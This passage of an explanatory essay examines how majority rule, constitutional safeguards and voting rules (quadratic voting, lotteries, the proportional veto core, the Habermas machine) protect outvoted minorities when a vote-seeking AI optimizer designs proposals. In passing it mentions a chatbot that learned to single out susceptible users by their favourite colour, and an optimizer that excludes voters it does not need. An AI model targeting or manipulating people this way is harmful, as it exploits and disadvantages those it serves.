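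Maps that spread a party's voters thinly are vulnerable to swings in the vote. Suppose a party has 240 supporters among 500 voters in five districts of 100. It can win four districts with 55 votes each, leaving 20 supporters in the fifth, or win three with 65 each, leaving 45 in the other two. If six of its supporters in every district change sides, the party loses all five seats under the first map but keeps its three under the second.

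A party that wants as many seats as possible may therefore take a risk that a party concerned only with keeping its majority would avoid. The safer map also gives the party's opponents two seats instead of one. Rewarding every seat gives the party a reason to take seats from its opponents, whereas rewarding every vote in the five-voter budget gave the optimizer a reason to include more people.

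## How well do constitutions protect people who are outvoted?

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was an ordinary law, and six judges could narrow it. People who write constitutions try to give minorities firmer protection. They can put some decisions beyond the majority's reach, require courts to review more strictly any laws that burden certain groups, let a group delay or block a measure, or let the group govern itself.

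### Rights, self-government and vetoes

A constitutional right prevents a majority from choosing some plans. Most constitutions let a large enough majority amend even basic rights, but Germany's forbids any amendment that would affect its guarantee of human dignity. Suppose every voter in the five-voter budget had a right to at least 10 units. An optimizer could still give three voters about 26.7 each and the other two 10 each. The right would halve each outvoted voter's loss, but the optimizer could still choose which two voters get the smaller share.

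Rights do less for people whom the majority ignores. The voter who fell ill and needed 30 units would gain nothing from a right to 20.

Self-government changes who votes on a question. German speakers make up less than 1% of Italy's population but about two thirds of the province of South Tyrol, which runs many of its own affairs. A group scattered among others can have cultural self-government instead. In Brussels, for example, Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities run separate schools in the same streets. This arrangement suits schools better than taxes or defence, which are hard to divide by language.

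A new border also creates a new minority. Protestants were a minority in Ireland as a whole but a majority in Northern Ireland, where Unionist parties governed without a break from 1921 to 1972 and many Catholics suffered discrimination in housing and public jobs. The settlement of 1998 therefore gave both communities a form of veto. Belgium and Bosnia have vetoes too:

| Veto | Who can use it | What happens next |
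|---|---|---|
| Belgium's alarm bell procedure | Three quarters of the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking members of a house of parliament | The house suspends the bill, and the cabinet, in which the two language groups have equal numbers apart from the prime minister, has 30 days to respond before the house decides |
| Northern Ireland's petition of concern | 30 of the 90 members of the Assembly | The measure needs a majority that includes majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of votes with at least 40% from each |
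| Bosnia's vital national interest | A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house | The measure needs a majority of the delegates from each of the three peoples |

The alarm bell only delays a bill and sends the dispute to a body where neither side can outvote the other. The other two safeguards can stop a measure completely.

A veto changes whom a proposer must satisfy, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people left out. It can shift losses to people who have neither a veto nor a needed vote. If voters 4 and 5 could each veto the five-voter budget, an optimizer could give 33.3 units each to voters 1, 4 and 5 and nothing to voters 2 and 3.

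### Which minorities should judges protect?

The best-known theory of judicial protection for minorities began with a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). In that case, the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk with added vegetable oil between states, and said that judges should normally presume economic laws to be constitutional. In footnote four, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that this presumption might be weaker in three situations. The first is when a law appears to conflict with a specific right in the Constitution. The second is when a law restricts the political process through which people can normally get bad laws repealed, for example by limiting the vote. The third is when prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop the political process from protecting them.

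American courts later turned this idea into levels of scrutiny. An ordinary law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. If a law classifies people by race, the government has to prove that it serves a compelling interest and goes no further than that interest requires.

The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a full theory on the footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted to explain how unelected judges could overrule elected legislators without simply imposing their own values. He compared the judge to an antitrust regulator, who steps in when a market stops working but does not set prices. On this view, judges should intervene when the people in power block others from replacing them, or when a majority's representatives burden a minority out of hostility or a prejudiced failure to see what the two groups have in common. Losing a vote does not by itself justify intervention.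 For example, burglars always lose votes on burglary laws, but this does not mean the political process has failed.

Critics replied that judges cannot tell prejudice from justified disapproval without making moral judgements, which Ely had hoped to avoid. The objection has merit, because the burglar example works only if everyone already agrees that burglary is wrong.

Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, argued in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) that the footnote picks out the wrong groups. Political bargaining rewards organization, and a visible, close-knit minority is fairly easy to organize. Its members know one another, can put pressure on those who don't help, and may be numerous enough in some districts to elect their own representatives. People who can hide their membership have a reason to stay silent and let others take the risk, as many gay people did at the time. The poor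 are scattered and seldom act as a group. Ackerman still thought courts should strike down racist laws, but on the grounds that racism is wrong rather than that its victims lack bargaining power.

Visibility helps a minority's opponents as well as its organizers, which weakens Ackerman's point. Organizing also achieves little for a persistent minority if nobody will make a deal with it.

His argument applies better to an optimizer than to a legislature. A vote-seeking system could combine age, rent, commuting distance and past turnout to find people who are unlikely to vote or whose votes are hard to win. Such a group would have no name, and its members would not know they belonged to it. The chatbot that learned to recognize susceptible users by their favourite colour shows how little information a system can need to pick out a group. No list of protected groups would include these people,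 so in an American court a plan that disadvantaged them would normally need only a rational basis.

Even a legally protected group may get little help if the harm is a side effect. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The challenger had to show that the legislature acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. An optimizer that takes money from people whose votes it doesn't need fits the second description. European Union equality law also covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Challengers there don't have to prove intent, but judges still start from a list of protected characteristics.

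### Swiss citizenship votes

The clearest evidence that courts can restrain a majority comes from Switzerland, where municipalities decided whether immigrants could become citizens. In the early 1990s, about 79% of municipalities let residents vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly. Most of the others left the decision to an elected council. In 2003 the Federal Court ruled out secret ballots on citizenship because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and must therefore be given reasons, which a secret ballot doesn't provide. After another ruling in 2004 and new cantonal laws, about 600 municipalities had to hand these decisions to their councils.

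In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change to compare the two methods. They followed 1,360 municipalities from 1991 to 2009, comparing each one before and after the switch and allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%.

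Better applicants are an unlikely explanation, because an application took three to five years to reach a vote, so nobody could have timed it to meet a friendlier council. The switching municipalities had also followed the same trend as the others for five years before the switch. The switch made no difference to immigrants married to Swiss citizens, whose applications went to a federal office.

The same residents elected the councillors, and the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party held council seats roughly in line with its local vote. Hainmueller and Hangartner therefore attribute the change mainly to the duty to give reasons that a court could check. Swiss law lets a municipality reject someone for poor language skills but not for their origin. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) found that origin had influenced voters more than any other characteristic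 of the applicant. People from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

These applicants gained most from the switch, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The effect was largest where the People's Party was strong and close to zero where it was weak. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils also approved more people in the year after their municipality lost many appeals. Assemblies showed no such increase, but this finding rests on only 79 yearly observations.

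Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that votes on whole groups would go worse for minorities, because people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to. Another reason for caution is that councillors who approved a qualified applicant took nothing from anyone, whereas protecting the losers of a budget vote costs the winners money.

The duty to give reasons worked because it was hard to find a lawful reason for rejecting a qualified person. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, so a court reviewing an AI system's proposals would need to compare similar cases as well as read the explanations.

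### Civil rights on American ballots

American evidence is more plentiful but harder to interpret. Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) examined more than three decades of ballot measures on housing, school desegregation, gay rights, official English and AIDS. Voters approved 78% of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with 33% of all initiatives and popular referendums. Supporters of minority rights lost 34 of the 43 contests on gay rights.

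*Elections and the Role of LGBT Issues in the United States* (Magni, 2020) reports that Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler later looked at 90 measures on gay rights and AIDS and found that minorities did better in larger jurisdictions, as Madison would have expected. Donald Haider-Markel, Alana Querze and Kara Lindaman then studied 143 measures up to 2005. They found that supporters of gay rights had lost 71% of them, and their results cast doubt on the advantage of larger jurisdictions. Between 1998 and 2012, voters in 32 states considered constitutional bans on same-sex marriage, and the bans failed only in Arizona in 2006 and Minnesota in 2012. In the other states, majorities used their constitutions to prevent legislatures from granting this right to a minority.

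A count of lost votes cannot show whether legislatures would have done better. Haider-Markel and his co-authors compared ballot measures with legislatures and found that legislatures also produced results against gay people most of the time, according to Donovan and Tolbert's *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (2013). Legislatures also passed almost all of the South's segregation laws. In his dissertation *Majority Rule* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Lewis compared states with and without citizen lawmaking and concluded that it tends to put minorities at greater risk, though the effect may depend on how much public support they have. Lax and Phillips (2009) found that state institutions had little or no effect on gay-rights policy. Where policy departed from public opinion, it was usually more conservative than voters wanted, so the legislature could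 be a greater obstacle to gay rights than the public.

Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that Gamble and others had looked only at measures aimed at minorities. They used exit polls on 51 California propositions between 1978 and 2000 to estimate how often otherwise similar voters were on the winning side:

| Voters | All propositions | Issues minorities considered most important | Propositions aimed at minorities |
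|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Minorities usually won because white voters disagreed with one another. White people cast about 68% of the votes by 2000, but on a typical proposition only 61% of them took the same side. That is about 41% of all votes, which is not enough to win. The rules would not have stopped white voters from winning on their own if more of them had agreed.

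Counting victories treats every proposition as equally important. In 1994, 63% of white voters and 23% of Latino voters supported Proposition 187, which denied most public services to immigrants living in the country illegally. A Latino voter who lost on it might not feel that winning two votes on bonds made up for the loss. Measures aimed at minorities made up less than 5% of the total, so they barely affect the overall figures.

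What reaches the ballot also matters, because when nearly every measure would take something away, a minority that wins only keeps what it had. Dyck and Lascher identified 15 California initiatives from 1946 to 2016 to restrict minority rights and one to expand civil rights. The Williams Institute (2009), a research centre at UCLA, counted 120 ballot measures on discrimination against LGBT people, including 115 to remove or prevent protections or to require hostile treatment.

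A vote can harm a minority even if the minority wins. Donovan and Tolbert followed the same people through the 2004 campaigns over same-sex marriage and found that religious people in states that held a vote felt less warmly towards gay people afterwards than before.

The results differ elsewhere. In *Direct democracy and equality*, Krämling, Geissel and colleagues studied national votes in the freer countries of the Global South and Oceania and found that more outcomes favoured equality than reduced it. In *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, Vatter and Danaci (2010) concluded that a popular vote's effect on a minority depends heavily on how well integrated the minority is and whether voters see it as an out-group.

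### How protections fail

A veto can protect a group from harm, but it can also block something the group merely dislikes. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly used the petition of concern, a form of veto, more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016. The Democratic Unionist Party had enough seats to use it alone. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 to allow same-sex marriage, and the party's petition blocked the measure. A veto meant to protect two religious and national communities thus kept a different minority, same-sex couples, from benefiting from a majority vote. Since 2022, a petition has needed signatures from more than one party.

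Bosnia's constitution reserves the seats in its upper house and its three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination, but more than ten years later Bosnia had not changed the rule. Changing it requires the consent of the three peoples who benefit from it.

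Protections can also entrench a minority that is already powerful. Zimbabwe's first constitution, agreed in 1979, reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, who were a few per cent of the population. It also limited the new government's power to take over white-owned farmland. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories because a ban would deprive slaveholders of property. A rule that protects whoever has fewer votes protects powerful minorities as well as vulnerable ones.

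Courts often follow the majority. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that the Supreme Court seldom opposes a lasting national majority for long, because presidents keep appointing new justices. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court declared that laws restricting a single racial group were immediately suspect, but still upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Court has sometimes gone further than the public, as in 1967, when it struck down bans on interracial marriage while most Americans still disapproved of such marriages. Lewis notes that many state judges have less freedom to do this because they must seek re-election from the same voters whose measure they would overturn.

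### Slow governments and reluctant officials

These protections all developed under governments that acted slowly and through many people. A court has no army, so it depends on officials to carry out its rulings. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee west. In 1957, by contrast, President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court order admitting Black students to a white school.

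Officials can also protect a minority by delaying a policy or not carrying it out. Donovan and Tolbert note that California's measures on official English and bilingual education either went unimplemented or were easy to defy. Official reluctance also delayed school desegregation in the South for years, so it doesn't reliably protect minorities. But it makes any policy harder to impose, and software that directly calculates and pays benefits removes many of the people who could refuse to carry a policy out.

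Constitutional protections can also be too slow. Belgium's cabinet has 30 days to answer an alarm-bell motion, and a constitutional case can take years. An AI system could revise a benefits formula every week, so a court would be judging a version no longer in use. It could also divide a large loss into cuts too small for anyone to sue over. Rejected Swiss applicants knew they had been rejected, but people who receive slightly less under a new formula may never learn that others received more.

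Finally, oppression has usually been difficult for rulers because people resist it. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that rulers respect constitutional limits when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and will act together against one. A ruler can prevent this united resistance by mistreating one group and sharing the proceeds with another, the same strategy used to build a winning coalition. The victims can still strike, refuse to pay or leave, much as the rich players in Koster and colleagues' game stopped contributing. That threat weakens if machines can do the victims' work.

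## Would a different decision rule protect the minority?

A majority may hold back because it expects the minority to resist, even when the voting rule does not restrain it. In the online essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers what would happen if a powerful AI system removed that restraint. He imagines an AI that works out what billions of people want and chooses its actions by the Condorcet criterion, which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote.

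Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and, other things being equal, would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An outcome that includes the harm then beats the same outcome without it by 51 to 49. Any AI that satisfies the criterion therefore inflicts the harm, even though the minority cares about it far more than the majority does.

In the five-voter budget, the criterion normally selects no division, because every division loses to another. But if voters 1, 2 and 3 shared a household and cared only about its total income, giving the household all 100 units would beat every other plan.

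Cederborg points out that the criterion comes from the study of ordinary elections, where the winners hold limited offices and face formal and informal checks. In that setting, nobody can suddenly oppress 49% of the population without sacrifice or risk, and a majority with only a weak desire to persecute the rest will not start a civil war to do it. If an AI could make resistance hopeless, the majority would lose nothing by persecuting the minority.

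The first very powerful AI systems will probably not serve the combined wishes of humanity, because developers would rather have an AI that follows their own instructions. But the owners of those systems could later use them to build one that does serve those wishes, and governments that shared control of a system might settle on "what everyone wants" as a compromise. The choice of decision rule would then matter a great deal.

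### Requiring more votes

A supermajority rule requires more votes than a simple majority. If the five-voter budget needs four votes, the optimizer can give 25 units to each of four voters and nothing to the fifth. Under a two-thirds rule in a town of 30,000 voters, a plan can still pass with nothing in it for 10,000 of them.

Under unanimity, no plan can beat the rival plan, because none gives all five voters more than 20 units. This protects everyone here only because the rival plan happens to divide the units equally. Unanimity would equally protect a rival plan that gave 80 units to voter 1 and 5 to each of the others, so the rule favours whoever does well when a vote fails.

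Anthony McGann argued that supermajority rules protect the worst-off less well than simple majority rule does, because they make it harder for people who have lost to recover. Suppose the current plan gives 33.3 units each to voters 1, 2 and 3 and nothing to voters 4 and 5. Under simple majority rule, voters 4 and 5 can win over one of the three by offering slightly more than 33.3, and keep almost 33.3 each. If they need four votes, they have to win over two of the three, which leaves less than 17 for each of them. Under unanimity they cannot recover at all. A higher threshold does, however, make people less likely to lose in the first place.

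The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a different drawback of high thresholds in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which rule a person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. Such a person has two drawbacks to weigh. One is the harm that other people's decisions may do to them, which is greatest if any individual can act for the whole group. For example, if anyone could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, everyone would order too many. This harm falls as more people have to agree and reaches zero under unanimity.

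The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must agree. It rises most steeply near unanimity, because few or no other voters are left to replace someone who refuses. Suppose the optimizer finds a way to raise the budget to 150, so that everyone could have 30. If four votes are enough, the others can drop a voter who asks for too much, but if all five must agree, one voter can hold out for almost 70, since the other four would still get slightly more than 20 each. If several voters hold out like this, the group may never agree.

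The best rule has the lowest total cost. As an illustration, suppose that each supporter of a project gains 10 units and everyone else loses 20. The table shows the worst such project that each rule lets through, with invented figures for the cost of reaching agreement:

| Votes required | Average result per voter | Cost of agreement per voter | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | +4 | 2 | +2 |
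| 5 | +10 | 12 | −2 |

Requiring four votes is the best rule here, but with other figures a different rule would be best. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose different rules for different decisions. Where the group could take away someone's property, for instance, a person might insist on near-unanimity and put up with the long negotiations.

Their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement cost almost nothing. AI could bring that closer, because software can consult thousands of people and redraft a plan within minutes. But it would not stop people from holding out, because a voter whose consent is essential can still demand 70 units from a negotiator that never tires.

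### The case for a bare majority

The Rae-Taylor theorem is the best-known argument against raising the threshold. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed the result, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved it. Rae also imagined a person choosing a rule in advance, but one who simply wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. With five voters who decide by tossing coins, the rules compare as follows:

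| Votes needed for a change | A given voter gets the result they want | An unwanted change passes | A wanted change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 5 | 53% | 0% | 47% |

Simple majority rule does best because it treats the two kinds of disappointment as equally bad. If an unwanted change hurts more than one and a half times as much as missing a wanted one, requiring four votes is better, and if it hurts more than four times as much, unanimity is best. Rae's result is therefore compatible with Buchanan and Tullock's. A simple majority suits decisions where acting and failing to act carry similar risks, but decisions that could ruin someone call for a higher threshold.

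In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) extended the comparison to people who care about some decisions more than others. They considered rules that treat all voters alike and give nobody a reason to vote dishonestly. In many settings, simple majority rule gives everyone the best expected result of any such rule, but in some settings where people's preferences are correlated, another rule is better for everyone. Both results assume that voters are interchangeable in advance, but members of a persistent minority are not interchangeable with other voters.

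### Letting people show how much they care

Cederborg's 49% lose because a vote does not measure how much anyone cares. Storable votes, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, address this by letting people save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose five voters each get two votes to use on two proposals. Two of them care mainly about the first proposal and cast both their votes on it. If the other three divide their votes evenly, the pair wins the first proposal by four votes to three and loses the second. But if the other three also care mainly about the first, they will cast both their votes on it and win by six to four.

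Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman tested this in laboratory experiments in which one group was always the minority. The minority won about as often as theory predicted, mostly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little. The minority's gains left the group as a whole only slightly worse off, if at all.

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes for an option at a cost equal to the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs one coin and two cost four (*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, 2020). Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a person with twice as much at stake will buy about twice as many votes, provided that everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that this condition does not strictly hold when people vote strategically, but that with many voters the rule still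 comes close to choosing the option with the greatest total benefit.

Quadratic voting would reject the harm in Cederborg's example. It would also reject a project that gives three voters 10 units each and takes 20 from each of the other two, because the losers have more at stake. But the vote is tied when the optimizer takes money from two voters and gives it to the other three. The three voters who would get 33.3 gain about 13.3 each compared with the rival plan, or 40 in total, and the other two lose 20 each, also 40 in total, so both sides buy the same number of votes. Quadratic voting can therefore prevent a majority from reducing the total value, but it does not favor any particular way of dividing a fixed total.

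Casella and Luis Sanchez compared both rules with majority voting by simulating thousands of elections from Californians' survey answers about four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. Both rules let minorities win some votes and raised the expected total benefit. Minorities won more often under quadratic voting, and the expected total benefit rose more, but there were also more cases in which a minority won although the majority had more at stake.

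Neither rule was designed for a proposer that studies the voters. An AI that controls the agenda could make one hostile proposal after another until a minority has used up its limited stock of votes. If voters pay for votes with real money, a poor minority runs out even sooner. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) examines a version of quadratic voting in which voters spread a fixed budget over several issues.

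Adding up the strength of people's preferences can also give too much power to someone with very narrow wishes. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales each person's scores so that everyone's vary by the same amount across all options, then picks the option with the highest total. Bob gives one option the top score and every other option the lowest. Because his scores hardly vary, the rescaling stretches them a lot. If there are a million options and an ordinary person likes half of them, Bob's preference for his favourite outweighs the opposition of almost 500 people. With 10²⁰ options, it outweighs the opposition of about five billion.

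Quadratic voting with a fixed number of credits has a milder version of this problem. Someone with 100 credits who cares about only one issue can cast ten votes on it, while someone who spreads 100 credits over 100 issues casts one vote on each.

### Settling votes by lottery

A majority that is certain to win has no reason to bargain. Drawing a single ballot at random and carrying out that voter's wishes would remove that certainty. In the five-voter budget, a selfish voter would then have a one-in-five chance of getting all 100 units and would otherwise get none. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20, so all five have a reason to agree on an equal split before the draw.

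Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this idea to a powerful AI. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each person is represented by a delegate, who negotiates with the others on the assumption that a lottery will settle the vote. According to Cederborg, the 51% would give up their plan at once, because the other 49% would have an almost even chance of imposing whatever they liked.

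But the lottery also gives bargaining power to people who want to hurt others, because the others will give up more to prevent a worse harm. Suppose four of the five voters would choose an equal split if drawn, while voter 5 would take everything. The four each face a one-in-five chance of losing 20 units, so each would give up 4 to avoid it, and voter 5 can bargain for 36 units. Now suppose voter 5 would rather make the others suffer, and each of them would find this as bad as losing 50 units. Each would then give up 10, and voter 5 could get 60.

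With billions of people in the lottery, one hateful person has little chance of being drawn. To get much out of the others, that person would have to want something billions of times worse than an ordinary loss, while a group of one in a thousand would need a harm only a thousand times worse. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, small groups cannot gain much this way, but a very capable AI could inflict far worse things than any human ruler has. The lottery is safer where other rules restrict what the winner may do, as in the investment game, where the players chose between two ways of sharing out a fund.

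### Only changes that harm nobody

A rule that lets the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements would also remove this advantage. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the five-voter budget, no plan qualifies if the rival plan is the starting point. If the budget grew to 110, the optimizer would have to give everyone at least 20, but it could still give the extra 10 units to three voters and leave the other two at 20.

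Cederborg argues that among billions of people, anything an AI could do, including nothing, would harm someone. If some people are worse off when heretics go unpunished, for example, then both punishing the heretics and sparing them harms someone. A rule that allowed only harmless actions would therefore leave the delegates with no options to vote on.

This argument counts a person's distress at how other people live as a harm. A narrower definition, limited to people's own bodies, freedom and property, would permit some actions, though probably few public policies. Even a useful road lowers the value of somebody's house. Compensation would help, but somebody would have to decide how much was enough, and the owner would have a reason to exaggerate the loss.

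Cederborg thinks the problem is asking an AI to do what a group wants at all. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the group disagrees about nothing else. An AI that serves the group changes Dave. Cederborg concludes that a safe AI would have to give each person meaningful influence over which wishes about that person it adopts. This is attractive for decisions about someone's habits or body, but harder to apply to a shared budget. Every plan for the 100 units sets each voter's share, so if this influence amounted to a veto, any plan would again need unanimous approval.

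### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas machine applies a majority-based rule to statements instead of money. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on groups of about five people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. This process produced several winners, which the group ranked, and the same rule picked one. Members wrote criticisms of that statement, and the machine used these criticisms to draft a second round of statements.

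The voting rule is the Schulze method, which satisfies the Condorcet criterion, meaning that a statement wins if it beats every other statement in a head-to-head majority vote. If three of five members rank the same statement first, it therefore wins however much the other two dislike it. When there is a majority cycle, the method compares chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, by the narrowest victory in each chain.

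Members preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted all the texts into numbers that represent their meaning. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions came closest to each group statement. The minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36.

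These results are better than one would expect from the voting rule alone. A likely reason is that the machine can add a sentence about the minority's concerns to a statement without taking much from the majority, whereas the five voters share a fixed budget, so every extra unit for one has to come from another.

However, the weights measure which opinions a statement resembles, not whether the minority was content with it. Outside readers found no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. After the discussions, more people held the initial majority's opinion in 29% to 32% of rounds, and more held the minority's in 20% to 26%.

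Minorities can also lose influence before any vote takes place. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing the views of people who considered themselves a minority. In the *Habermolt* system (2026), each person's AI agent can add a statement when it judges that an important position is missing. But the Schulze method still picks the winner, so a minority's statement can reach the ballot with little chance of winning.

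Developers could change an AI mediator's voting rule without rebuilding the rest of the system. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that they could choose a rule designed to give minorities more influence, and notes that developers tried a rule based only on the most dissatisfied member in an earlier version.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Habermas machine's treatment of minorities is only an average result, with no guarantee for any particular group. In their hypothetical example, a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method chooses it.

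They propose the proportional veto core instead, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It consists of the options that no group can block, when each group's power to block grows with its share of the voters. A group *T* among *n* voters can block a proposal if there is a set *S* of other proposals that every member of the group prefers to it, and

share of proposals in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

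where |*T*| is the number of people in the group. A group with 30% of the voters can therefore block a proposal if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives. The shares refer to what the generator, the model that drafts the proposals, tends to produce. In the example of the insult, even a group of 2% could block it, because its members prefer the other 99% of the drafts.

The rule would also protect the 49% in Cederborg's example, as long as they prefer more than 51% of the AI's possible plans to the one that hurts them. Hateful people gain less from it than from a lottery, since they can veto a plan but cannot impose one. They could still block plans that other people like.

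In the five-voter budget, one voter is 20% of the electorate. A voter who gets nothing can therefore block a plan alone only if the generator offers that voter something in more than 80% of its proposals. Whether this happens depends on the generator:

| What the generator proposes | Proposals that give a particular voter something | Can a lone loser block a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to one voter, chosen at random | 20% | No |
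| 33.3 units to three voters, chosen at random | 60% | No |
| 25 units to four voters, chosen at random | 80% | No |
| Half the time the four-voter plan, half the time an equal split | 90% | Yes |

Two losers can block a plan together only if more than 60% of the proposals give something to both of them. If the generator proposes only three-voter plans, 30% do, so the pair cannot block any of these plans either. If half of its proposals are equal splits instead, 65% do, and the pair can block a plan that leaves both of them with nothing. Neither could block it alone, because a single loser would need to get something in more than 80% of the proposals, and each gets something in exactly 80%.

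The veto therefore protects people only from plans that are unusually bad for them compared with what the generator typically produces. If the generator were an optimizer trained to win three votes, plans that exclude people would be typical, and the veto core would allow them. Chooi and colleagues recognize that the generator must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a politically neutral language model, or picking a voter at random and writing a proposal from that person's point of view. The second method is reasonable for statements of opinion, but for a budget with selfish voters it produces the result in the first row of the table.

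Protecting small groups also limits the majority. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of rules with an adjustable setting, which somebody still has to choose. The proportional veto core is at one end, and moving towards the other end gives majorities more power and minorities less protection.

### Testing the veto core

To find a proposal close to the core, Chooi and colleagues have the generator draft a batch of statements. Randomly chosen voters then take turns striking out the statement they like least until one is left. The number of drafts and votes needed depends on how close to the core the result has to be, not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many.

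Chooi and colleagues compared a similar veto rule with familiar voting rules on six American political topics. For each trial, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement from each one's point of view, and ranked all 100 statements for each voter. The voting rules saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then measured how far each winner was from the core for the full 100. They did this by finding how much extra support, as a percentage of all proposals, the blocking condition would have to demand before no group could block the winner. Zero is the best score:

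| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Borda count | 0.75% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Schulze method | 1.08% | 0.30% | 0.33% |
| Most first choices wins | 8.65% | 1.58% | 1.28% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 0.82% | 0.72% |

The veto rule did best, as expected, since the measure is derived from the same idea. The Schulze method also did fairly well. Even on abortion, its winner would usually have survived any veto if the blocking condition had been slightly stricter. The main advantage of the veto core is therefore its guarantee in unusual cases, such as the one with the insult. On all six topics, picking the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random, because a statement can be the favourite of a few people and repel everyone else.

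The voters were simulated, and none of the statements cost anybody money, so the experiment does not show how real people would use a veto when a budget is at stake.

Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement itself. With voters of all political leanings, this worked nearly as well as the better voting rules. When all the voters were conservative, it did much worse. On abortion, the model's statement scored 28% (lower is better) when the model knew only the topic, compared with 18% for a random statement and 0.1% for the veto rule. When the model was given descriptions of 20 of the voters, its score fell to 11%.

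## Can protection be written into the objective and checked?

A veto helps an outvoted group only if the system that writes the proposals sometimes treats the group well. Developers can also change that system directly by forbidding some plans or rewarding it for something besides votes. Koster and colleagues tried neither approach on their vote-winning system, so claims about them rest mainly on theory.

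### A guaranteed floor

The simplest constraint guarantees everyone a minimum, as a constitutional right can. With a floor of 15 units in the five-voter budget, an optimizer that maximizes the chance of winning three votes gives two voters exactly 15 units and the other three 23.3 each. The floor cuts each loser's loss from 20 units to 5, but the losers get nothing above it because any further units do more to secure the three votes when they go to the majority.

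A floor can also make exclusion less attractive, because taking only a few units from a voter can lose more support than the money wins elsewhere. The table uses the earlier formula for uncertain votes, where *k* measures how sharply votes respond to money. It shows how often a plan wins if it holds two voters at the floor:

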